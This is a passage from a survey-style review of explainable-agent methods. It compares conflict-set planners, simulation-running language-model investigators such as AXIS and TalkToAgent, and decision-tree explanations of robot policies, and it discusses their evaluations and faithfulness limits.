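The users of the afternoon planner have more goals than they can achieve in one afternoon. They make some goals compulsory, and the planner searches for a plan that achieves these. The users then ask questions, change their selection and try again. Fouilhé and colleagues compute all their explanations from two kinds of set. Let G be the set of goals under discussion, and for any subset X of G, let τ(X) be the problem of achieving every goal in X.

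- A **minimal unsolvable subset** is a set C of goals for which τ(C) has no solution, although τ(C′) has one for every smaller set C′ contained in C. It is a conflict with nothing superfluous in it.
- A **minimal correction set** is a set R of goals for which τ(G \ R), the problem that remains after dropping R, has a solution, although dropping only part of R would not be enough.

Suppose the goals are shopping (S), cooking dinner (C) and taking the children to their sports match (M). Dinner and the match both fall in the evening, so no plan includes both. Each is possible alone, so {C, M} is a minimal unsolvable subset. The full set {S, C, M} is also unsolvable, but it is not minimal, because it stays unsolvable when shopping is removed. An explanation based on minimal subsets therefore leaves shopping out.

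To find the corrections, the program drops each goal in turn and checks whether the remaining goals are possible together. They are if it drops C, leaving {S, M}, or M, leaving {S, C}, but not if it drops S, leaving {C, M}. The minimal correction sets are therefore {C} and {M}.

A correction set must contain at least one goal from every unsolvable subset, since otherwise a conflict would remain. A program can therefore derive all the minimal corrections from the full list of conflicts. Both lists can grow exponentially with the number of goals.

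An earlier version of the method answered only why-not questions. Fouilhé and colleagues interviewed future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company and extended the method to six types of question. The first two questions in the table apply when the user has made both C and M compulsory and no plan exists. The others apply when the current plan achieves M but not C.

| Question | Computed result | Answer |
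|---|---|---|
| Why is there no plan? | {C, M} | Dinner and the match conflict. |
| How can I get a plan? | {C} or {M} | Give up dinner or the match. |
| Why is dinner not in the plan? | {M} | It conflicts with the match. |
| What if I insist on dinner? | {M} | You lose the match. |
| Can I cook dinner? | {M} | No. |
| How can I cook dinner? | {M} | Cancel the match. |

The why-not, what-if and "can" questions use the same computation. If Q is the set of goals the user asks about and T is the set the current plan achieves, the program takes every minimal unsolvable subset C that lies within T ∪ Q, removes the goals in Q from it, and keeps the smallest sets that remain:

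E(Q) = min { C \ Q : C is a minimal unsolvable subset and C ⊆ T ∪ Q }

Here C stands for any conflict, not for cooking. When the plan achieves only the match and the user asks about dinner, the conflict between them lies within T ∪ Q, and removing dinner from it leaves {M}. When the user asks about shopping, no conflict lies within T ∪ Q, so E(Q) is empty and she can add shopping without losing anything.

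The question "Can I cook dinner?" gets a plain no because, in the sample answers that Fouilhé and colleagues collected, human planners never considered giving up a goal that the plan already achieved. A user who takes the answer literally may think dinner is impossible, although it only requires cancelling the match.

The language model first decides what to do with each message. There are four routes:

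- If the question fits one of the six types and concerns a known goal, it goes to the program that computes conflicts.
- If it fits a type but mentions a new goal, a goal translator first expresses that goal in formal logic. For example, "never bring kids shopping" becomes a formula requiring that the children are never at the store.
- If it seems to be a follow-up to an earlier explanation, it goes directly to the part of the system that words the answers.
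- If it is unclear, unsupported or a request for help, the model that read the question replies itself.

GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, performs all the language tasks, with a separate prompt for each. When the system sends a question to the conflict program, it also shows the user how it interpreted the question.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested the system on 131 people. Of these, 66 typed their questions or picked from suggestions that the language model wrote. The other 65 chose questions from a fixed menu and received answers built from templates. Both groups had access to the same conflicts and corrections, so the study compared the interfaces. Participants had 15 minutes to choose among 19 goals, each worth one to three points, and the best possible total was 27.

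The language-model group averaged 20.8 points and the template group 20.5, which is not a significant difference. About one person in seven reached the maximum score in each group. The language-model group rated its interface as significantly more helpful and asked about half as many questions (11.4 on average against 22.8), partly because a question such as "Can I enforce any other goals?" triggers a separate query for every remaining goal. People in this group who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but this may be because motivated people do both.

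The question translator's score of 91 out of 100 also needs caution. Users picked 61.7% of the language-model group's questions from suggestions that the system had written to suit its own question types. If the sample of 100 had a similar mix, the model probably does worse on questions that people phrase themselves. The researchers switched off the goal translator to give everyone the same task, so the study did not test the translation of new goals. They also did not check the worded answers, so the study gives good evidence that people like the interface, but little about how often its answers are true.

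### Courses, jobs and intentions

*TRACE-cs* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) measured correctness. The system explains course schedules for a computer science degree with more than 200 available courses, and answers questions such as "Why not Data Structures in semester 5?" It stores the university's rules as logical clauses. For example, the rule that course c requires course p becomes "either c is not in semester s, or p is in an earlier semester."

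A language model extracts the courses and semesters from the student's question, and she confirms that it has understood her. A solver then adds her alternative to the rules. If this produces a contradiction, the solver looks for a smallest set of rules that produces it. The afternoon planner uses the same principle, but there the conflict is among goals. Each rule has a short English label, and the language model combines the labels into an answer.

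On 550 questions, all of the hybrid system's explanations were correct. GPT-4.1 alone, with the schedule, all the rules and several worked examples in its prompt, was correct on 54.1%. Its accuracy fell from 62% on questions that mentioned one course to 46.5% on those that mentioned six. Its answers were also twice as long as the hybrid system's, because it tended to list most of the applicable rules rather than only the few that mattered. The hybrid system took an average of 14.7 seconds per answer, compared with 4.3 for GPT-4.1.

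Vasileiou and Yeoh graded the answers themselves and did not test the system on students. They acknowledge that models trained for reasoning might narrow the gap. Language models have become much better at planning since GPT-4.1, so the 54.1% figure is a poor guide to current models.

TRACE-cs can explain why the rules exclude an alternative. Often, though, the rules allow the alternative but the result would be worse. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) covers this case with a system that recommends degree plans that bring a student's skills as close as possible to those her chosen job requires. If she asks why it recommended cybersecurity and not computational finance, a solver looks for a plan that includes computational finance and matches the job at least as well. If there is none, the solver returns a smallest set of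 clashing constraints, including the requirement that the new plan match the job at least as well. The system links these constraints in a graph and labels each with a sentence, and a language model turns the graph into an explanation.

The solver evaluates the alternative by the same measure that produced the recommendation, which avoids the mismatch Fox and colleagues warned about. Without the computation, a language model may base its answer on a false premise. In an example from Lera-Leri and colleagues, it treats the user's alternative as impossible when the rules allow it. Explanations produced with the graph contained more of the relevant reasons and fewer errors.

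All these systems explain results by examining a problem. A belief-desire-intention agent has explicit beliefs and goals, so an explainer can look up its reasoning instead. In *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (2025), Yan, Burattini and colleagues attach a logger to agents written in the programming language Jason. The logger records when an agent perceives something, changes a belief, adopts a goal, selects a plan or starts an action. Software turns these events into sentences and explains each event by citing the earlier events that caused it. If a car turned left, the explanation might cite a new belief about traffic on the main road and the decision that followed.

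Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in a short paper with the same title, specify the causal links. For developers, the explainer explains an event by citing the nearest goal that belongs to the same intention. For designers, it traces an action to the intention behind it, and that intention to a goal. Yan and colleagues have not yet built a third level for ordinary users, which would describe events in terms of the system's purpose.

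The explainer works without a language model. One could be added to interpret questions and improve the wording, and the reasons would still come from the log. The design is therefore well suited to why-questions, since the explanation names a goal the agent actually adopted. Yan and colleagues point out that the quality of an answer depends on the rule for linking causes. A why-not question may also need information about the options the agent rejected, which a trail from action to goal does not include.

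### What the guarantee covers

The computed result is guaranteed to be correct, provided that the formal description is right and the query captures what the user meant. In the afternoon planner, this guarantee covers the lists of conflicts and corrections but not the sentences that the user reads.

A correct result does not always faithfully explain what the planner did. Suppose the afternoon plan includes the match but not shopping, and the user asks why. The program finds no conflict and replies that she can add shopping. This is true and useful, but it doesn't explain the omission. The planner left shopping out because it only has to achieve the compulsory goals, and shopping wasn't one of them. Similarly, when several course timetables satisfy all the rules, the solver may return any one of them, and no rule explains why it didn't return another. Computed conflicts therefore answer "why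 not?" only when the alternative was impossible, or worse by the planner's own measure.

An error in the formal description has different consequences depending on whether the planner and the explainer share that description. If they share one that has the match ending at seven when it really ends at five, the planner will leave out dinner, and the explainer will cite a conflict that does not exist. The explanation is false about the family's evening but faithful to the planner, which acted on the same mistake, and it may even help the user find the mistake. If the explainer has its own description, an error in it can make the explanation unfaithful as well as false.

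Defenders have a partial remedy for errors that a language model makes when it writes the description. In *From Errors to Proofs* (2026), when the solver finds no solution, it extracts a smallest set of contradictory statements and returns them to the model, which checks them against the original text and revises the description, up to a fixed number of times. This catches mistakes that make the problem contradictory, but it can miss an omitted rule because the description may still have a solution without it. Kambhampati and colleagues propose that human experts review the description once for each domain, which could catch such omissions but takes skilled work.

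Misunderstood questions are easier to deal with because the user knows what she meant. TRACE-cs waits for her to confirm its interpretation, while the afternoon planner shows its interpretation and continues, so she has to notice any error herself.

A question outside the supported types gets no computed answer. The afternoon planner, for example, cannot explain the length of a journey or the order of two errands. Defenders reply that more types can be added. Sarwar handles eight kinds of question about plans, including why one action was not replaced by another, why an action did not come earlier or later, and whether the plan could have been shorter. For each, his system builds a modified problem in which any valid plan does what the user suggests, and then plans again. But someone has to design the modification for every new kind of question, while a language model will attempt any question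 immediately. The safe response to an unsupported question is to say that it is unsupported, which the system can do only if the language model recognises it.

Answers to follow-up questions can also go unchecked. One example in the afternoon planner's prompt lists five conflicts, and the user asks which would remain if she gave up cooking lunch. The sample answer correctly names two. To answer similar questions in new cases, the language model must go through the list and remove every conflict that involves the abandoned goal, and no program checks the result. Fouilhé and colleagues reduce the risk of error by giving the model the full lists of relevant conflicts and corrections and telling it to use nothing else. A stricter design would send every follow-up that changes the goals back to the conflict program. This would take longer, and the computation was already slow enough that the researchers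 had to prepare all conflicts and corrections for the study in advance.

Even when its input is correct, the language model can word it wrongly. In *Explaining Hitori Puzzles* (2025), a language model that received correct proof steps often described the short, trivial ones imprecisely. Templates avoid this problem, and in the afternoon study they led to plans about as good as those made with the language model. If only faithfulness mattered, it would be better to remove the language model from the output, but people found it more helpful and needed to ask fewer questions. A designer could get both faithfulness and helpfulness by printing the computed conflict next to the language model's prose.

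The design also depends on the agent having a representation for the language model to translate into. The afternoon planner has explicit goals and actions, and a belief-desire-intention agent has a readable record of its decisions. A delivery robot with a learned policy may have neither. A program can still compute how the robot behaves when run under chosen conditions, but choosing those conditions takes more than translation.

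## The case for letting the language model investigate by running simulations

In the investigator design, the language model chooses the conditions under which the agent runs. It might extend the delivery robot's deadline, block a corridor or force the robot into corridor A. It then uses the results to answer the user.

People ask questions that no fixed list anticipates, which is the main reason to let the language model run simulations. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, by Boggess, Kraus and Feng, presents a method that answers three types of question about teams of learned agents, "when", "why not" and "what". The afternoon planner of Fouilhé and colleagues handles six types. Neither list clearly covers "How could vehicle 0 have avoided the collision?", which is one of the questions Gyevnár and colleagues put to AXIS. Answering it requires thinking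 of other things the car could have done and checking whether they would have prevented the collision. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about driving, so it can suggest braking earlier or waiting for the other car to clear the junction, and a simulator can test each suggestion.

Earlier methods require more work from designers. CEMA needs a probabilistic model of how a scene might have continued, and others need a list of the features that could matter. AXIS needs only a simulator in which it can override an agent's actions, and most environments for training agents allow that.

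Supporters can also argue that the simulation results don't depend on the language model's opinion, and that anyone who doubts them can repeat the run. But the language model still decides which simulations to run and what to conclude from them, and those decisions cause most of the problems with this design.

### How AXIS investigates a lane change

AXIS builds on the counterfactual effect size model, a psychological account of how people pick out one cause among many. According to the model, people imagine similar situations and choose the factor that correlates with the outcome across them. For example, when a drunk driver crashes into a tree, people blame the drinking, even though the tree was also necessary for that particular collision. They imagine the drive with different weather or on a different road, and in these cases the car crashes when the driver is drunk but not when the driver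 is sober. Removing the tree makes little difference, because the drunk driver would have crashed anyway.

To imitate this, Gyevnár and colleagues give the language model four commands:

- `add` places a new vehicle in the scene, with a starting point and a destination.
- `remove` takes a vehicle out from the start.
- `whatif` makes a vehicle carry out a manoeuvre from a chosen moment.
- `what` looks up a vehicle's state and action at a chosen moment.

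The manoeuvres have names, such as "change left", "exit" and "stop", because language models process long lists of steering angles and accelerations poorly. After each command, the simulator replays the scene with the change, and software turns the result into text. The text includes the reward of the vehicle the user asked about, split into parts such as jolting and time to the destination.

The language model works in rounds. In each one, it issues one command, reads the result and drafts an explanation. It can stop when it judges that it has enough information, up to a limit of ten rounds, and then writes a final explanation from everything so far. It used about five rounds on average.

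In one scene, vehicle 0 is driving in the right-hand lane. Vehicle 1 cuts in from the left and slows down sharply to turn right at a junction, where vehicle 2 is waiting. Vehicle 0 moves into the left lane, and the user asks why. The published example contains four commands:

| Command | Result | The model's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| `what(1, 40)` | Vehicle 1 was changing lanes to the right | Vehicle 1 was merging into vehicle 0's lane |
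| `remove(1)` | The remaining vehicles keep to their lanes | Vehicle 0 changed lanes because of vehicle 1 |
| `whatif(0, [follow-lane], 40)` | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane, with a new reward | Staying would have been less safe and less efficient |
| `what(2, 60)` | Vehicle 2 was giving way | Vehicle 2 had no influence |

The final explanation is that vehicle 1's lane change blocked vehicle 0's path and slowed it down. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 wrote that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space, which is nearly the opposite.

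The four conclusions are not equally well supported. Removing vehicle 1 changes the circumstances and lets vehicle 0's own planner respond, so it is good evidence of what prompted the lane change. Forcing vehicle 0 to stay in its lane tells us about its reasons only because the simulated cars plan by search, so comparing rewards resembles what their planners do. The conclusion about vehicle 2 has the weakest support because the model only looked up what vehicle 2 was doing. The model should have removed vehicle 2 as well to show that it had no influence.

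AXIS also departs from the psychological model by having the language model judge informally, from a few simulations, how closely each factor correlates with the action, whereas CEMA calculates this.

### What the driving tests found

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten simulated scenes with up to five vehicles. All drivers behave sensibly in five scenes, another driver behaves irrationally in two, and a vehicle is out of sight in three. They asked 22 questions and used five language models, each of which also answered from the log alone. Smaller models, with up to seven billion parameters, copied text from the prompt and proposed no meaningful experiments.

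Another language model, Claude 3.5, judged the explanations. It scored each one for correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with an expert's account of the scene. It also used each explanation to predict vehicle 0's destination and next manoeuvre, choosing from four options for each.

| Model | Correctness, alone → AXIS | Goal predicted, alone → AXIS | Next manoeuvre predicted, alone → AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|
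| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models, and goal prediction improved for four of them. The paper's headline gain of 23% in goal prediction is a relative increase, such as from 59% to 73%. On the 22 questions, each of those four models made three to five more correct predictions.

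Without any explanation, the judge picked the right goal in 56% of cases and the right manoeuvre in 53%. Llama's unaided explanations therefore made the judge worse at predicting the next manoeuvre, and using AXIS corrected this. DeepSeek-V3's explanations made the judge worse at this only when the model used AXIS. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the explanations from the reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, confused the judge by mentioning too many causes. This test is easier than predicting behaviour in new situations, because the judge makes its predictions about the same scene that the explanation describes.

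The explanations were rated by a language model and not by people, and there is some evidence that such ratings differ from people's. Three of the five models scored lower with AXIS on a separate measure of how satisfying and complete the explanations seemed. The judge often objected that explanations lacked exact times and distances, which people may not want. The correctness scores depend less on taste because the judge had an expert's account to compare with, but those accounts can contain mistakes. In the preprint's appendix, Gyevnár and colleagues describe a car that moves into the right-hand lane to turn right. In the expert account given to the judge, the car moves left, so an accurate explanation of that scene might have lost marks.

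A more serious limit is that the AXIS figures in the table come from its best round for each question, which the researchers chose by the explanation's combined score for correctness and preference. A model working alone had only one attempt. A real explainer could not choose this way, because it would need the judge's scores and, for correctness, the expert's account of the right answer.

The appendix also gives scores averaged over all rounds. When these are weighted by the number of questions in each scene, Llama's gain in correctness is about 0.03 points, compared with 0.45 for its best rounds. The gain for o4-mini drops from 0.64 to 0.26, and DeepSeek-R1's gain of 0.27 becomes a loss of 0.07. GPT-4.1 keeps nearly all of its gain, and DeepSeek-V3's gain increases slightly. These averages include drafts written after only one or two runs, so they probably understate the quality of the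 final explanations, which are what a user would read. Running simulations probably helped some of these models, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Experiments the models did not propose

AXIS did well on scenes with rational drivers and poorly on scenes with irrational ones. In one of these, vehicle 1 slows to a stop at a crossroads as if it were waiting to turn left. Vehicle 0 pulls out, vehicle 1 suddenly drives straight on, and they collide. In another, vehicle 1 keeps swerving between lanes. Gyevnár and colleagues found that the language models mostly ignored vehicle 1's behaviour and wrote about vehicle 0. The models seemed to treat all drivers as rule-following, and they never proposed a simulation that forced a driver to act irrationally.

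They needed that experiment because the simulator's own drivers plan sensibly, so a replay may leave out the behaviour that caused the collision unless someone adds it back.

The models had similar trouble with hidden vehicles. In one scene, a building blocks vehicle 0's view to the left. Vehicle 0 sees vehicle 1 stop on the main road, infers that it is giving way to an unseen car, and waits as well. The prompt warned the models that there might be hidden vehicles, but they either missed the hidden car's role or assumed that every vehicle except vehicle 0 was hidden. The available commands could have helped. `whatif` could have made vehicle 1 drive on, to test whether its stopping made vehicle 0 wait. `add` could have put a car behind the building, to test whether vehicle 1 would then stop.

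A well-chosen experiment is of little use if the model misreads the result or forgets earlier ones. Around the seventh round, Llama tended to remove a vehicle it hadn't tested before and then base its whole explanation on that one result. Its scores fell, then mostly recovered in the next round.

Language models have shown a more general weakness in choosing tests. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) adapted a classic psychology experiment in which the participant sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and has to discover the hidden rule they follow by proposing other triples and learning whether each one fits. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes" even if the rule is only that the numbers increase. Trying a triple that breaks the suspected rule, such as 1, 2, 9, would reveal the mistake. Eleven language models often favoured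 triples that fitted their current guess. Qwen3-32B, when it reasoned before answering, tried about seven such triples for every one that went against its guess.

The same habit could mislead a language model investigating the delivery robot. Suppose the model guesses that the robot takes corridor B because the deadline is tight, and then tries deadlines of 8, 9 and 11 minutes. The robot takes corridor B every time, whether its choice depends on the deadline or it never enters corridor A. Only a test with a looser deadline, such as 15 minutes, could prove the guess wrong.

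When Jhaveri and colleagues prompted the models to consider opposites or to look for two complementary rules, the average success rate of the models that reasoned before answering rose from 42% to 56%. The AXIS prompt only has the model choose a command or stop, so adding a request for a simulation that might refute the current explanation would be an easy improvement.

Joint causes are another difficulty. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave people and language models a machine and four objects. Under one rule, either of two objects could switch the machine on, and under the other, it needed both. The participants chose their own tests. When the machine needed both objects, o4-mini identified the objects and the rule in only 6 of 24 trials, compared with 18 when either was enough. Many driving actions also have joint causes. For example, a car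 may stop only when another vehicle is approaching and the gap is too small.

GPT-5 solved 22 of the 24 harder trials, a higher success rate than that of the adults, 34 of 51 of whom succeeded. However, it needed more tests than the best people, averaging 10.4 against their 8.5. All five models in the AXIS study date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so current models would probably choose better experiments. But Samiei and colleagues' problem had only 32 possible answers. Nobody can list every possible reason for a car's behaviour, and a model can't test a cause it hasn't thought of.

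Some researchers would give the language model less authority. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues that language-model agents should help people inspect data and understand methods, while causal conclusions should come from formal algorithms, explicit assumptions and human experts. The paper is about finding causes in datasets, but AXIS could follow the same principle. The language model would suggest what to vary, and a fixed procedure like CEMA's would run enough variations to calculate which factors mattered. This would take more computation, and the procedure would still miss any factor that neither the designers nor the language model suggested.

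### TalkToAgent and the water tanks

The four AXIS commands can add, remove and redirect vehicles, but they can't make the road icy or give a car a different planner. Letting the language model write code is one way round such limits. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *TalkToAgent* for a learned policy that controls two pumps feeding four connected water tanks. The policy is meant to keep the water in the two lower tanks at target levels, but each pump affects both of those tanks, so correcting one level can disturb the other.

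TalkToAgent divides the work among five language-model roles:

- The coordinator reads the question and picks a tool.
- The coder writes any program that the tool needs.
- The evaluator checks whether the program does what the user asked.
- The debugger suggests corrections when it fails.
- The explainer puts the results into words.

The coordinator can choose among five types of question. Two are about the action itself: which measurements most influenced it and what outcomes to expect from it. The other three are about alternatives: a different action ("What if we set the voltage of pump 1 to 2.5?"), a different way of acting ("more conservative") and an entirely different policy ("Why don't we use an on-off controller instead?").

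Kim, Chen and colleagues wrote 90 test questions, and GPT-4.1 matched 96.7% of them to the right tool. The smallest model they tried matched 85% to 89%. Many of the errors were harmless because some requests, such as "keep the same action", fit more than one of the five question types. The researchers wrote the questions with these types in mind, so we can't infer much from the results about what happens when users ask for something else. This part of the system only matches questions to a fixed list of tools. The system starts to investigate when the coder creates an alternative that nobody had prepared.

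For the on-off controller, the coder writes a policy that switches each pump between a high and a low voltage, depending on whether the water level is above or below its target. A simulator runs this policy for 200 seconds in place of the learned one. In the published example, one level drops sharply below its target and the other overshoots. If the code crashes, or the evaluator finds that it doesn't match the request, the debugger advises the coder, which tries again up to ten times. Across ten such requests, each repeated seven times, the debugger clearly reduced the number of attempts and failures. The coder can write only simple rule-based policies, and more advanced control methods produce an error message.

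The comparison gives an engineer a good reason to prefer the learned policy to an on-off controller, but it does not explain why the policy acts as it does.

Questions about expected outcomes raise a similar problem. To answer "What is the agent trying to achieve in the long run?", the coder splits the reward into separate objectives, such as the level in each tank, and the simulator forecasts when each will improve. The calculation divides the total expected reward Q from taking action a in state s, and following policy π from then on, by objective k and time t:

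Q(s, a) = E[ Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ,ₖ ]

Here rₜ,ₖ is the reward for objective k at time t, E is the average over possible futures, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. In the published example, the second tank's level improves first, and the explainer tells the user that the agent is prioritising it. The forecast shows the order of improvement, but not whether that order reflects the policy's priorities or just the plumbing.

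Kim, Chen and colleagues tested the final explanations least, discussing only a few examples. In one, a user asks about reversing the pump actions to stop a tank's level from first moving away from its target. According to the main text, the reversal immediately eased this problem in the first tank but worsened it in the second. According to the sample answer in the supplement, it made the problem worse and destabilised both tanks. If both accounts describe the same simulation, at least one is wrong.

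### "What if it were more cautious?"

A learned policy has no setting for caution, so TalkToAgent changes the actions. It takes the recorded actions aₜ and computes new ones bₜ:

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + α(aₜ − bₜ₋₁)

The language model picks α to match the user's wording. Setting α = 1 reproduces the recorded actions. For "cautious" or "calm", the model picks a value between 0 and 1, which makes the actions change more gradually. For "aggressive", it picks a value above 1, which exaggerates the changes.

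Suppose the agent raised a pump from 2 volts to 6 and kept it there. With α = 0.3, the first new voltage is 2 + 0.3 × (6 − 2) = 3.2. The next two are about 4.0 and 4.6, so the pump approaches 6 volts in shrinking steps. The simulator then computes what the water would have done.

The policy plays no part in these new actions. It output the recorded 6 volts in response to the water levels in the original run. In the altered run, the pump delivers less water, so the levels differ and the policy might have output 7 volts by then, but the formula still uses the recorded 6. The user therefore gets an action what-if, which shows the result of changing the voltages more gradually for a while before the original policy takes over again.

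Kim, Chen and colleagues compare the method to tuning a conventional controller, and an engineer who says "more conservative" may well mean smoother pump movements. Others may mean an agent that keeps the water further from the top of the tank, or one that gives more weight to avoiding sudden changes. The agent's training reward already contains a small penalty for sudden changes, so testing this last meaning would require increasing the penalty and training a new policy. The new policy's actions could differ a lot from the smoothed ones. Smoothing may even produce behaviour that few people would call cautious, because slower pumps could let the water stray further from its target.

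TalkToAgent could get closer to the agent with tools it already has, because the programs that the coder writes may call the original policy. A program could ask the policy what it would do in each new state sₜ of the altered run, and then move only part of the way there:

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + α(π(sₜ) − bₜ₋₁)

This would still be the old policy with a restraint added, but it would at least respond to what was happening in the tanks.

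The choice of α is also somewhat arbitrary. GPT-4.1 always picked a suitable value in the tests, but a wide range of values counted as suitable, and in the published example the user specifies α = 0.3, so the model doesn't have to choose. An explainer could run several values and report whether the answer depends on α. It should also state how it interpreted "cautious", because the user can't tell from the conclusion alone.

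### The policy and the simulator

AXIS and TalkToAgent both have to run the agent's policy, which is easy for its manufacturer but may be impossible for a customer or an accident investigator. AXIS's simulator must also approximate the policies of the other drivers, because they have to react when AXIS changes one vehicle's behaviour. Gyevnár and colleagues simulated the other drivers in their tests, but nobody has access to the policies of drivers on a real road.

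Simulations can answer some questions more reliably than others. If a user asks whether the car would have changed lanes without vehicle 1 there, the answer depends mainly on the car's own planner, which the manufacturer can run. But what would have happened if the car had stayed in its lane depends on how hard the driver behind would have braked. If simulated drivers braked more readily than real ones, staying in the lane would look safer than it was.

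*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for systems in which a language model controls equipment. Its model of how the controller picks an action describes the real controller, but its model of the environment is an approximation, such as a digital twin (a detailed simulation of a particular piece of equipment). The paper also represents chance and background conditions explicitly, which is necessary for questions about a single occasion, such as last Tuesday's delivery.

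Kim, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator may not be available. One substitute is a model that has learned to predict how an environment will respond. For agents that work with software, this can be a language model. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that observations may reveal only part of what an action changes. Deleting a file, for example, may produce no message. A learned simulator could therefore predict the messages correctly but fail to record the deletion, then make a wrong prediction several steps later when the agent tries to open the file. Using a language model as the simulator also weakens the argument that the results are independent of the investigating model's guesses, because the simulated results would also be guesses, possibly from the same model.

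Even an accurate simulator is no use without access to the policy. A customer who has only a year of recordings of the delivery robot can't run these experiments, and can only look for patterns in what it did.

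## The case for explaining an agent from its observed behaviour

Like the customer with the delivery robot, outside auditors often have only recordings to work from. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues point out in *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) that audits depend on the goodwill of an agent's developers. An explainer that needs only recorded states and actions can do without that goodwill. It also works the same way for a neural network, a hand-written program or a language model, so a company with robots from five manufacturers could use one explainer for all of them.

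Another advantage of recordings over simulations is that the people and vehicles in them are real. People also explain one another from observed behaviour all the time. Zhang and colleagues compare their method to the mental models we form of other people, pets and robots. Such a model can help us plan around them even if it is wrong about their inner workings.

The difficulty is finding a pattern in thousands of recorded steps. A language model that sees only a few of them tends to fill the gaps with guesses based on how such agents usually behave.

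### A decision tree between the robot and the language model

Zhang and colleagues developed their decision-tree method in two papers in 2023 and a revision in 2025. They tested it mainly on a simulated rescue in a 20-room building, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims, some of whom are under it.

To fit the tree T, a program looks for the one with the lowest average penalty

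E[ L(a, T(s)) ],

where a is the action the agent took in state s, and L is the penalty when the tree's choice T(s) differs from a. For each decision, the language model receives the path, meaning the branch of tests that applies to that state, along with the action, a description of the task and a few worked examples.

The prompt in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* also says that a fact present in the observation but missing from the path may not matter to the agent. This lets the language model explain why the agent ignored something as well as why it acted. In one exchange, a user asks why the medic did not consider a victim in room (2, 2). The model replies that the victim may not have been in the medic's observation, or that rescuing the victim may not have been part of its criteria at that moment.

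The simulated robots followed hand-written rules, so the researchers knew the right answers. "Rescue" robots cleared rubble and treated victims as soon as they found them, while "search" robots explored every room first. The table shows how often GPT-4 identified the right strategy when given the path, sampled states and actions instead, or neither. Each figure comes from 20 explanations. In the ambiguous cases, both strategies would produce the same action now but different actions at the next step.

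| Robot and situation | Path | Sampled states and actions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, goal several steps away | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| Rescue, goal one step away | 100% | 75% | 90% |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, goal several steps away | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Search, one step away | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| Search, ambiguous | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is the strongest evidence for the method. Without the path, GPT-4 assumed that a robot in a rescue mission would rescue people, and it was wrong every time. The path showed it that the robot was checking only for unexplored rooms. A third type of robot moved in a fixed pattern and ignored everything else. GPT-4 identified this behaviour in 80% of cases with the path and almost never without it.

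The path was less helpful for details. When the search robot's goal was several steps away, only 25% of the explanations named the right destination. The path also gives little information about the robot's next action, because it contains only the tests behind the current one. After writing its explanation, GPT-4 still predicted the next action correctly in 80% to 95% of cases in five of the six situations. In the sixth, where the rescue robot was about to reach its goal, GPT-4 was correct in 40% of cases, compared with 75% when it had sampled states and actions.

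### What people gained from the explanations

In the 2023 study, 32 people compared explanations of ten decisions. They preferred the language model's explanations to a template that only listed the tests in the path, and they did not prefer a human expert's explanations to the model's.

To test whether the explanations were useful, the 2025 study had 29 participants watch part of a run, predict the robot's next action, read an explanation and predict again. The odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high with the path-based explanations as with no explanation, and 14 times as high as with explanations based on sampled states and actions. This suggests that the explanations based on samples made people's predictions worse. The path-based explanations did about as well as the human expert's.

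Yet the participants showed no significant preference for the path-based explanations over the sample-based ones. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation did not fit the robot's strategy but had still rated it equally or more highly, because it could have been true of a robot with a different policy. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about using people's ratings to judge faithfulness.

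Zhang and colleagues also counted hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. In 30 explanations from the first 2023 paper, the model produced significantly fewer hallucinations when given the path than when given sampled states and actions or neither. For the robot with the fixed pattern, the model made more factual errors with the samples than with no information, apparently because a model without information makes more cautious claims.

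An explanation with few hallucinations is not necessarily faithful, though. In the 2025 tests, the hallucination rate did not correlate significantly with how well GPT-4 predicted the next action. An explanation can get a room number wrong and still identify the strategy, or describe every room correctly and attribute the wrong strategy to the robot. Participants' judgements of which explanations contained hallucinations also did not significantly match which ones actually did.

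### Follow-up and what-if questions

*Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lets users ask for clarification, ask what the robot is likely to do next, or ask what it would do if one feature of the scene were different. The evidence on such conversations is thin. In the first 2023 paper, five people each discussed four decisions with the system. They mostly found the conversation unnecessary when the robot did what they expected, and helpful when it explored every room before rescuing anyone. The study recorded whether people found the replies helpful, which doesn't show whether the replies were true.

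What-if questions are a particular problem because the language model is given only one path through the tree. Suppose that path includes the condition that room (1, 1) is unexplored, and the user asks what the robot would do if it had already explored that room. The decision would then follow a different branch, which is not in the prompt, so the language model would have to guess.

An easy improvement would be to have a program send the changed state through the whole tree and give the language model the new path and action. The answer would then be right about the tree, but it would be right about the robot only if the tree still imitates the robot in the changed state. The explainer can't check this for a situation that never occurred, whereas for a why-question about a recorded decision it can at least check that the tree chooses the action the robot took.

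### Summarising a whole policy

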